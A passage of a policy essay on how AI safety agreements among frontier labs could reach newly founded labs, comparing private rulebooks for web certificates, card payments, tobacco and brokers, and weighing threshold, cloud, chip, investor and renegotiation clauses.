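Excluding newcomers can also weaken the agreement. A lab that never receives the members' warnings has nothing to lose by ignoring their standards, and a lab that had no part in writing a rule can tell customers and legislators that its rivals designed the rule to hurt it. Cohere's behaviour suggests that exclusion matters. It had signed at Seoul, but it attacked the three labs' plan in September, then in November signed the Paris Call, which was open to others. The Canadian government's investment may also explain the Paris signature.

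Meta and Nvidia behaved similarly. 李 reports that a White House plan for a public-private regulator stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. Days after news of SAFA broke, both men were gathering support for the Accord, which Zuckerberg had helped draft. They may simply have preferred a weaker text, but people seem more willing to accept rules they helped write.

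## Which private rulebooks in other industries reach new firms?

Some private rulebooks cover a new firm from the day it opens, even though it had no part in writing them. The firm accepts the rules because it can't otherwise get something it needs, such as a place on web browsers' lists of trusted companies or a bank that will process card payments. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning doesn't yet have anything like this to withhold, although Hassabis modeled it on one of these rulebooks.

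### Web certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a digital certificate showing that the site belongs to that web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. A browser accepts a certificate only if it traces back to an authority on the browser maker's list, known as a root store. An authority that isn't on browser makers' lists has almost nothing to sell to public websites, because visitors to its customers' sites would see a full-page warning.

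Certificate authorities and browser makers write the common rules, the baseline requirements, in a group called the CA/Browser Forum. According to its *Bylaws*, the group has "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others", so it can't enforce the rules. They bind certificate authorities because browser makers insist on them.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, requires every authority on its list to follow the baseline requirements and pass an audit at least once a year. A new applicant must also prove that it has complied continuously since it created its cryptographic key, so it has to follow the rules before it has any customers. Mozilla charges no fee and makes its decisions through a public process. It also warns authorities not to assume that trust passes to a new owner. An authority must notify Mozilla before a sale, and if the sale adds risk, a public discussion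 follows. No similar process applied to xAI's safety commitments when SpaceX bought the company.

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) is stricter with newcomers than with certificate authorities already on the list, because applicants must meet extra requirements as well as the general ones. Google uses applicants to introduce improvements that it later demands of everyone, although the extra requirements look like protection for incumbents. For example, it first required newcomers to support automatic renewal of certificates, and it will apply a similar requirement to existing authorities from March 2027.

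A vote in 2019 showed how little power the authorities have over the rules. Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to about a year. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records that all seven members on the browser side voted in favour and the authorities voted 20 to 11 against. The proposal failed because it needed two-thirds of the authorities' votes. Early the next year, Apple announced that it would impose its own 398-day limit from 1 September 2020, as the certificate authority DigiCert recounts in *Three, Two, One, Liftoff on One-Year TLS Certificates*. Mozilla soon asked whether to adopt the same limit, in a discussion of a notice by Apple's Wilson (2020). Although the authorities had won the vote, they couldn't sell certificates that Apple's devices would reject.

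Browser makers also remove authorities that break the rules. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (June 2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established American authority. Google cited six years of compliance failures and promises of improvement that Entrust hadn't kept. Certificates issued before the 12 November cut-off kept working until they expired, which gave websites time to find another supplier.

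In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust said that it had made its recent errors because it misread the requirements, and that its attempt to fix them had caused more errors, none of which affected security. Apple and Mozilla set their own cut-off dates for later in November, according to *Google Chrome and Mozilla to Distrust New Issuance of Entrust Certificates*, by Entrust's competitor DigiCert. Entrust (2025) announced the sale of its public certificate business on 29 January, seven months after Google's decision, and no court or regulator had to act to bring this about.

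This gives browser makers a lot of power. Mozilla can remove a certificate authority at any time, for any reason, and doesn't have to explain why it accepts or rejects an applicant. Google runs its own certificate authority, so it makes decisions about its competitors. Public incident reports make an unfair removal easier to spot, but they don't give the authority a right to stay.

The rules also cover only the public web. Google's policy doesn't apply to an authority that issues certificates only for a company's internal sites. Similarly, many AI safety duties don't apply to a model that a lab keeps internal.

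### Payment cards

A shop that takes cards needs an *acquiring bank*, which processes the payments and passes the money to the shop. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks require everyone who stores, processes or transmits card data to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS).

A bakery that opens next week has no contract with Visa, but the duty still reaches it through its bank. McDermott's *ICYMI*, a law firm's guide, explains that the networks put the standard in their operating rules and bind the acquiring banks to it by contract. The banks then put the same duty in their contracts with shops and with the companies that handle the shops' payments. A contract term that makes one firm impose a duty on the next is called a *flow-down clause*. Visa's rules make the bakery's bank responsible for ensuring that the bakery and any payment companies it uses comply.

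If the bakery refuses to sign, the bank can turn it away. A bakery could survive on cash, but an online shop would struggle without card payments. If the bakery signs and then breaks the rules, it may have to pay a fine. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Are there any plans to provide a common structure of penalties* (2012) confirms that the card networks set the fines. The council, which maintains the standard, publishes no official schedule of fines. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) cites industry estimates of $5,000 to $100,000 a month.

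The duty to follow PCI DSS reaches nearly everyone, but many firms don't comply. Help Net Security's *Weak enforcement keeps PCI DSS compliance low* reports that compliance fell steadily after 2020 and was below the estimates for American health privacy rules (92%) and European data protection law (roughly 87%), though these estimates are hard to compare because the requirements differ. A plausible reason for the weak enforcement is that the banks that police the shops also earn money from them. A bank that cuts off a careless shop loses a customer, whereas Mozilla loses no fees when it removes a certificate authority.

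Checks are also light. Most businesses fill in a questionnaire about their own security, and the standard is mainly enforced after a breach, according to TechCentral.ie's *PCI DSS*. A small shop can therefore ignore it for years without anyone noticing.

Visa rewards some shops for using safer technology. A qualifying shop no longer has to verify its compliance each year if at least 75% of its transactions go through chip terminals or certain systems that encrypt or replace the card number. A similar rule for AI could reduce paperwork for labs with proven safeguards, although no safeguard for frontier models is yet as well tested as a chip card.

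### Tobacco

In November 1998, the four largest American cigarette makers settled lawsuits by 46 states over the cost of treating smokers. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, they accepted limits on advertising and lobbying and agreed to pay the states every year indefinitely. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief in Fifth Circuit Tobacco Master Settlement Case*, which is critical of the agreement, puts the payments at $206 billion and the added cost at about 35 cents a pack.

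A cigarette maker that stayed outside could have undercut the others by most of that 35 cents. The negotiators foresaw this and invited other companies to join. The Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019) calls these later members "Subsequent Participating Manufacturers". Those that joined within the first few months paid nothing on sales up to roughly their old market share, which gave existing firms a good reason to join quickly. A company that joined later, or that didn't exist in 1998, had to pay on all its sales.

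The states passed escrow laws for companies that refused to join the settlement. Such a company must put money into a locked account for each cigarette it sells, and the total is close to what it would have paid as a member. The state can draw on the account if it later wins a lawsuit against the company. Otherwise, the company gets the money back after 25 years. These laws reach new firms because states control legal access to the market and can ban the sale of a company's cigarettes if it doesn't pay.

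The states had a strong incentive to pass these laws, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *The Non-Participating Manufacturers Adjustment And The Model Statute* explains. If the members lost market share to outsiders, their payments to the states could fall. The settlement's formula ignores the first two percentage points lost since 1997 and generally cuts payments by 3% for each further point. A seven-point loss could cut a $6 billion annual payment by 15%, or $900 million. A state that passed the model escrow law and enforced it diligently was exempt from the cut.

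The first escrow laws let a company get back any deposit above the state's own share of what the company would have paid nationally as a member. A company that sold only in a state due 2% of the national payments could recover about 98% of its deposits almost immediately. Small manufacturers used this loophole by selling in only a few states, and they took sales from the members until the states changed their laws.

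The members then claimed reductions in their payments, and the states replied that they had enforced their laws diligently. In 2012, three of the largest companies reached a deal with 19 states that released $4 billion to the states and gave the companies credits, according to CSP Daily News' *Tobacco Cos. Forge Deal Over MSA Disputes*. Other states stayed in arbitration, and it took until 2013 for arbitrators to rule that six of them hadn't diligently enforced their laws in 2003.

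The escrow laws made tobacco companies outside the settlement bear a similar cost, but didn't impose its limits on advertising. An AI version that only charged outsiders a fee would have the same weakness, since a careless lab could pay without becoming more careful. The tobacco arrangement also gave the states a financial interest in protecting the largest companies' market share, which is what critics of AI safety agreements fear.

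### American brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, industry-funded body that oversees American brokers. It writes rules, inspects firms, and fines or expels violators. A new broker must apply to FINRA before it can serve the public, and the requirements include fingerprints for certain staff, according to FINRA's *How to Apply*.

Section 15(b)(8) of the federal Securities Exchange Act forbids a registered broker to trade unless it belongs to a national securities association or trades only on an exchange where it is a member, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. For ordinary brokers, that association is FINRA, so a broker that refuses to join can't do most kinds of business.

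FINRA's predecessor dates from 1939, but brokers did not have to join until 1983. Even before then, many firms found it hard to stay out, because the law allowed members to agree to charge outsiders the same prices as the general public and deny them the discounts that dealers gave one another. AI companies would need permission from Congress to copy this arrangement safely, because antitrust law limits group refusals to deal.

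For decades, the SEC exempted from the compulsory system some firms that traded with their own money and had no customers, even if they did a lot of trading away from the exchanges they belonged to. The SEC has since decided to rescind this exemption, with two narrow exceptions (SEC, 2023).

Lawfare published a proposal for a FINRA for AI in April 2026, before Hassabis proposed one in July. It called for an industry body with binding rules that the government could approve or change. Google adopted a version of the idea in June, as Lawfare later noted. Hassabis's proposal also included federal supervision, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), but the three companies' September plan left it out.

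If AI companies set up a body like FINRA without a law requiring membership, new labs can decline to join. Expulsion would also be a much weaker penalty. An expelled broker has to close or find some narrow business that the law still allows, whereas an expelled lab could keep selling its models and would mainly lose some goodwill.

A purely private body for the AI industry would also lack an independent check. The Cato Institute notes that the SEC supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and keeps authority over major decisions. A small broker that thinks FINRA has treated it unfairly can appeal to the SEC, but a small AI lab with the same complaint about the private body might have to bring an antitrust case.

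A law would solve these problems only if it gave the government enough control. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours free markets, objects to the FINRA model on constitutional grounds. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision. An AI body that could shut down a lab's business would probably need similar review.

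### A controlled necessity

The four rulebooks all reach new firms because members, their suppliers or the state control something those firms can't do without.

| Rulebook | What a new firm needs | Who controls it | What happens if the firm refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates | A place in browsers' root stores | Browser makers | Browsers warn users away from its customers' sites |
| Payment cards | An acquiring bank | Card networks, through banks | It can't take cards |
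| Tobacco settlement | The legal right to sell cigarettes | State governments | It pays into escrow or loses the right to sell |
| Brokerage | FINRA membership | Congress and the SEC, through FINRA | It can't do most kinds of business |

Somebody has to be willing to withhold what a firm needs to do business, but it doesn't have to be the people who write the rules. The CA/Browser Forum has no power over a certificate authority, and the PCI council leaves enforcement to the card networks. Whether anyone is willing depends partly on money. Browser makers earn little from the certificate authorities they remove, while banks earn fees from shops that are careless with card data. The states pursued cigarette makers that hadn't joined the tobacco settlement because the states' own revenue was at risk.

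AI safety agreements currently offer newcomers nothing as important, and xAI matched the incumbents without belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. A new lab needs chips, cloud computing and capital, but most of the companies that supply them make money when another lab opens.

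## How could an agreement bind companies that do not yet exist?

An agreement can bind a future company only if that company later consents, most likely because it needs computing power or money from a supplier or investor that requires it to. Clauses in contracts for cloud computing, chips and investment could cover most new American labs. They wouldn't cover a lab in another country that relies on domestic chips, data centres and investors.

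A contract can't impose duties on a company that hasn't signed it. If the Accord's six signatories had written that every frontier developer must hire an external auditor, that clause would not legally bind a lab that opens next month. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes the same point about speed, noting that each company can slow only itself. The six can still make promises about their own conduct, including whom they sell to, rent to and invest in.

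A statute could bind new AI companies without their consent. Congress is considering one, the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the Accord's principles, according to Crowell & Moring. Until such a law passes, an agreement can cover new companies "automatically" only in the way that a bakery is automatically required to protect card data. A new company could refuse the terms, but it would then struggle to do business.

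The Accord doesn't seem to have a mechanism like this. Its four layers concern each signatory's own models. One line makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", which a signatory could cite to argue that its customers' safety is their own responsibility. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg called it "an accord that the whole industry could come to". But a newcomer faces no consequences for not joining.

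### A threshold and a deadline

With a threshold, an agreement can cover a type of company instead of a list of names. The wording might be:

> A developer that reserves enough computing power to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations shall sign this agreement within 30 days of doing so and before training begins.

Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary reviews also bases coverage on the model. PPC Land reports that the order applies to "covered frontier models", so coverage doesn't depend on which agreements the developer has signed.

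A signing deadline that runs from the start of training could come too late. With 100,000 chips like Reflection's, a lab could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. If it had 90 days to sign, it could finish and release the model first. Labs usually reserve that many chips months ahead, so a deadline that runs from the reservation would come in time.

Someone also has to keep the threshold up to date. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) recommends re-evaluating it constantly, because better methods reduce the computing power that a powerful model needs. If that requirement fell by two-thirds a year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2027 would take about 10²⁵ in 2029. The initial training of Reflection's Beam probably used about a seventh of the 10²⁶ threshold, so this clause would already fail to cover it.

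A capability threshold would cover an efficient lab, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and a lab could deliberately do badly on the test. An agreement could use both thresholds and apply whichever the lab reaches first.

A small secretariat could run all this cheaply. But a lab that ignores the deadline hasn't broken any promise, so the threshold is useful only if some company the lab depends on is willing to refuse to do business with the lab.

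### Clauses in cloud contracts

Heim and colleagues would give that job to the companies that supply computing power. They describe four roles for these companies: protecting models from theft, keeping records of who uses how much computing power, verifying what customers do with it, and cutting off customers who break the rules. They mainly had government rules in mind, but they note that a provider could also enforce its own terms of service. Those terms could include:

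> Before training a model above the threshold on this service, the customer shall show the provider a current certificate from an independent auditor. The customer shall include the same requirement in any contract to resell the capacity.

The last part makes this a flow-down clause. A customer that rents 20,000 chips and sublets half of them would have to pass the duty on.

Cloud companies could already do some of the checking. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing power the work has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider couldn't tell whether the customer had run a particular safety test, but it could check that a certificate exists and hasn't expired. Crowell & Moring note that new California laws create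 a process for validating AI auditors. The clause could require an auditor who has passed it.

Providers would also have to know who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that customers above a computing threshold go through identity checks like those at banks. It leaves open whether the scheme should also cover hardware suppliers and companies that use their own machines.

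Some of the Accord's signatories already rent out computing power. SpaceX rents chips to Reflection, and Google has a large cloud business, so either could add such a clause on its own. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the Accord, so a lab that disliked the clause could rent from them instead.

Changing an existing contract is harder. Reflection's deal with SpaceX could run for 42 months at the agreed monthly rate. SpaceX might have to wait until about the end of 2029 to change the terms, unless Reflection agreed to an amendment or wanted more chips. By asking for a change, SpaceX would also risk losing $1.8 billion a year in rent.

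A lab could evade the clause by splitting its work among providers. If it divided a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations equally among four, each would see a job below the threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share limited information to catch this. In 2024, Heim and colleagues could assume that a large training run needed all its chips in one place, but labs can spread reinforcement learning across sites more easily than the initial training. A lab could also move to a country whose providers don't ask, so Heim and colleagues think the scheme needs international support.

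A company that owns its data centres has no cloud contract to put a clause in. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to in-house computing. They also want extra outside scrutiny when the provider and the lab are one company or close partners, because both gain from rapid progress and might collude on false reports. A law would have to impose the duties on in-house computing, because a contract between a company and itself would have no practical force.

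Members could also attract newcomers by offering benefits for joining. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges deals between labs for computing power and data. It would charge a fee equal to the cost of the extra risk of catastrophe that faster progress creates, and labs that bypassed it would risk exclusion from later deals. The intermediary could also require its customers to sign a safety agreement. In the paper's model, labs prefer the intermediary partly because direct deals are costly to arrange and verify, although Reflection and SpaceX did make a very large direct deal.

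### Nvidia and the chip makers

A clause in chip sales would reach labs that own their data centres and smaller cloud companies like Nebius:

> The buyer shall follow this agreement if it trains models above the threshold, and shall not rent these chips to a developer that trains such models and has not signed it.

The seller has the most power before delivery. Once 100,000 chips are running in a lab's own building, Nvidia could sue over a broken promise, but it couldn't easily take the chips back. It could also refuse the lab's next order, and this threat would work as long as labs wanted each new generation of chips.

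Nvidia is the obvious company to go first, because it signed the Accord and supplies or funds so many of the labs that didn't. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, doesn't want AI to slow down. In September 2026, days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Huang urged tech companies to push forward (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026). "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," he said (The Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). He had sounded more cautious in August, saying labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026).

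Huang also said that Nvidia would never deliver anything unsafe or ship a product before it was ready, so Nvidia would only be asking its customers to do what it has promised to do itself. He could therefore accept a clause about audits while opposing one about speed. The Accord concerns only audits and controls, and in the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), it wouldn't slow the race.

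The same model suggests that if passing on the audits made safety research more productive, labs would respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which would cancel 26% to 34% of the gain.

Competition is probably a bigger obstacle than Huang's opinions. If Nvidia alone imposed the clause, Safe Superintelligence could go back to Google's chips. Google signed the Accord too and could impose the same clause, but AMD and Amazon also make AI chips and haven't signed. Each chip maker would have to decide separately, because a joint refusal to supply unsigned labs could break antitrust law.

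### Promises to investors

A *covenant* is a promise that a company makes to the people who fund it. Nvidia has invested in Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection, and Alphabet in Discovery Loop. Either investor could ask for a term like this in the next funding round:

> For as long as the investor holds shares, the company shall keep the Accord's four layers in place and send the investor its external auditor's full report each year.

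Investors can check such a promise more easily than cloud companies can, because they often receive confidential reports and sometimes have a board seat. Nvidia, for example, has already seen Safe Superintelligence's research.

Enforcement depends on how the investor pays. Nvidia would have little left to withhold if it handed over $2 billion at once, but if it paid $500 million a year for four years, it could delay the next payment when an audit was missing. The legal fees for drafting the covenant would be small, but the audits would cost more, and the investor might lose the deal.

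That last drawback is serious, because a famous founder can choose among investors. If ten funds want shares and only one asks for a covenant, the lab can sell to the other nine. An investor can also waive the covenant later, and would be tempted to if enforcing it delayed a release that would raise the value of its shares.

*Who Can Say No?* describes this as a general problem. It cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The paper argues that so much money has already been bet on speed that investors won't let the companies slow down. This argument is strong against covenants that require a pause but weaker against those that require an audit.

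Nvidia also differs from a fund that owns shares in one lab because a disaster at any lab could bring harsh limits on all of Nvidia's customers. Nvidia therefore has some reason to pay for caution even at a company where its stake is small.

### Mergers and departing founders

A successor clause keeps a promise alive when a company changes hands:

> The company shall not merge, sell its frontier models or move its research into a new company unless the buyer or new company first signs this agreement.

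The signatory's board has to act, and outsiders can check whether it did because most large deals become public. The main drawback is that a buyer may pay less for a company that comes with extra duties.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI shows why a successor clause would help. Musk signed the Accord for xAI, but the White House listed SpaceX among the companies at the meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). All of SpaceX may now have accepted the promises, or the White House may just have used the parent company's name. A successor clause would settle whether the promises cover SpaceX, and whether they cover the start-up behind Cursor.

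But few new companies start as a division of a signatory. Sutskever and Murati brought experience from OpenAI to their new companies, but they did not take a division with them. A buyer can also avoid a merger by hiring a company's staff without buying the company, as Microsoft did with Inflection. The clause could also cover mass hiring, but the duty would then fall on a company with hardly any staff left to carry it out.

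### Promises that wait for other signatures

A company may be willing to accept a costly rule only if its rivals do too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that a conditional commitment can solve problems that an unconditional one can't, and gives the example of a plan among American states. Each state promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have promised the same. For AI, the wording could be:

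> This commitment takes effect when developers with 80% of the computing power used for frontier training have signed it, including at least two that opened after 2022.

*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) adds secrecy. An administrator holds the signatures privately and publishes them together if enough people sign. Otherwise, "the letter and its signatures are destroyed". Cashman's contract is for people who fear being exposed alone, such as staff at a university. A lab might instead value secrecy because, if too few others signed, its investors would never learn that it had offered to slow down.

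A related paper, *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026), allows quotas for different classes of signer, like the quota for newcomers in the wording above. It also shows that such a contract can fail even when everyone would benefit. Suppose two labs would each gain $100 million if both signed, and signing costs each $20 million in legal work and preparation. Signing is worthwhile for a lab only if it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to sign, so if both think the chance is lower, neither signs.

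Cashman mentions an older idea that could help, which is to pay signers a bonus if the threshold isn't met. If a sponsor promised each signer $25 million in that case, a lab would be better off signing whatever the other lab did. The sponsor would lose money only if the plan failed, but it would need a lot of money for the labs to believe its promise.

When new firms enter, it matters how the members' share of the industry is measured. Suppose five of six frontier developers sign an agreement that lasts only while at least 80% of developers belong. If a new developer arrives and refuses to sign, the share falls from 83% to 71% and the agreement ends, although no member has changed its mind. Measuring the share by computing power instead makes this less likely. If the signatories had 90% of the computing power and the newcomer accounted for 3% of the new total, the signatories' share would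 fall only to about 87%.

A threshold commitment removes the fear of acting alone, but not the temptation to cheat once the agreement is in force. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, companies don't keep a voluntary pledge on speed. A threshold commitment therefore still needs auditors. It also doesn't bind a newcomer that chooses not to sign.

### Reopening the agreement

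A newcomer may refuse terms that its rivals wrote before it existed. Members could promise to reopen them:

> The members shall meet within 60 days after a new developer crosses the threshold and offer it a vote on the terms. This agreement shall end after 18 months unless the members renew it.

The closest published proposal, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), concerns governments. It recommends limiting AI development for a fixed period. A new organisation, set up at the start, would then specify the conditions under which development could safely continue. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

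*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason for the end date, also using a model of rival countries. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that secretly cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and its rival has less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. This rises to 25.5 months if the countries also do matched safety research that each can verify, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. These numbers depend on the example, but they suggest that members should spend the first period making monitoring cheaper.

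Outsiders could easily see whether a meeting took place, but they would find it harder to tell when a secretive lab had crossed the threshold. For that, the members would again need records from cloud companies or chip makers.

Reopening an agreement also gives members a chance to weaken it. A member that regrets signing could use a newcomer's arrival to demand lower standards for everyone. Disputes over terms have ended many cartels. To limit this risk, members could let the new talks change fees, votes and deadlines but require a large majority to lower a safety standard. If several labs crossed the threshold in one year, a single annual meeting would be more practical than a new negotiation for each.

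### Four newcomers

The table tests each design against four hypothetical labs that do not want to sign. The first rents all its computing power, much as Reflection does. The second has built its own data centres, as xAI did in Memphis. The third has no product or revenue, like Safe Superintelligence, and depends on investors and rented or newly bought chips. The fourth uses chips, data centres and money from a country outside the supply chains of the United States and its allies.

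| Design | Rents everything | Owns its data centres | Has no product | Outside US and allied supply chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and deadline, used alone | Fails: it can ignore the deadline | Fails: same reason | Fails: same reason, and it may hide its progress | Fails |
| Cloud clause | Works if the main providers all use it | Fails: it has no provider | Works if it rents | Fails |
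| Chip clause | Works through its provider | Partly: fails for chips it already has | Works if it needs new chips | Fails |
| Investor covenant | Partly: fails if other investors ask for less | Partly: fails if a rich founder or parent pays | Works best here, unless other investors ask for less | Fails |
| Successor clause | Fails unless it came from a signatory | Fails unless it came from a signatory | Fails unless it came from a signatory | Fails |
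| Commitment that waits for others | Fails: it can decline | Fails: it can decline | Fails: it can decline | Fails: it can decline |
| Renegotiation | Fails if it won't negotiate | Fails if it won't negotiate | Fails if it won't negotiate | Fails if it won't negotiate |

The best combination is a threshold that defines who must sign, clauses in cloud and chip contracts, and a covenant in each funding round. The cloud clause covers labs that rent computing power, and the covenant gives investors a way to inspect labs that have no product. The chip clause covers companies that own data centres when they next buy chips. A company that already has enough chips and pays for them from its own profits could refuse to sign for a year or two. SpaceX could probably afford to do this if it hadn't already signed.

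Even this combination works only if Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon separately make the same choice, and each has a commercial reason to let the others go first. Conditional commitments could help the suppliers as well as the labs, since each supplier could promise to adopt the clause once its rivals had. But lawyers would have to check whether such promises counted as a joint refusal to deal.

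None of the designs can make the fourth lab sign. If cloud companies elsewhere refused to host its models, it would lose some customers, but it could keep training. If it published the weights, anyone with enough chips could run them. Only its own government could impose duties on its training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that China and all the members of NATO sign, but even that agreement would leave out states with some ability to build frontier models.

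The number of Chinese labs that fit this description depends on where they get their chips. A lab that still wants Nvidia chips could lose access to them. The US government licenses exports of advanced chips, so it could put the same clause in an export licence.
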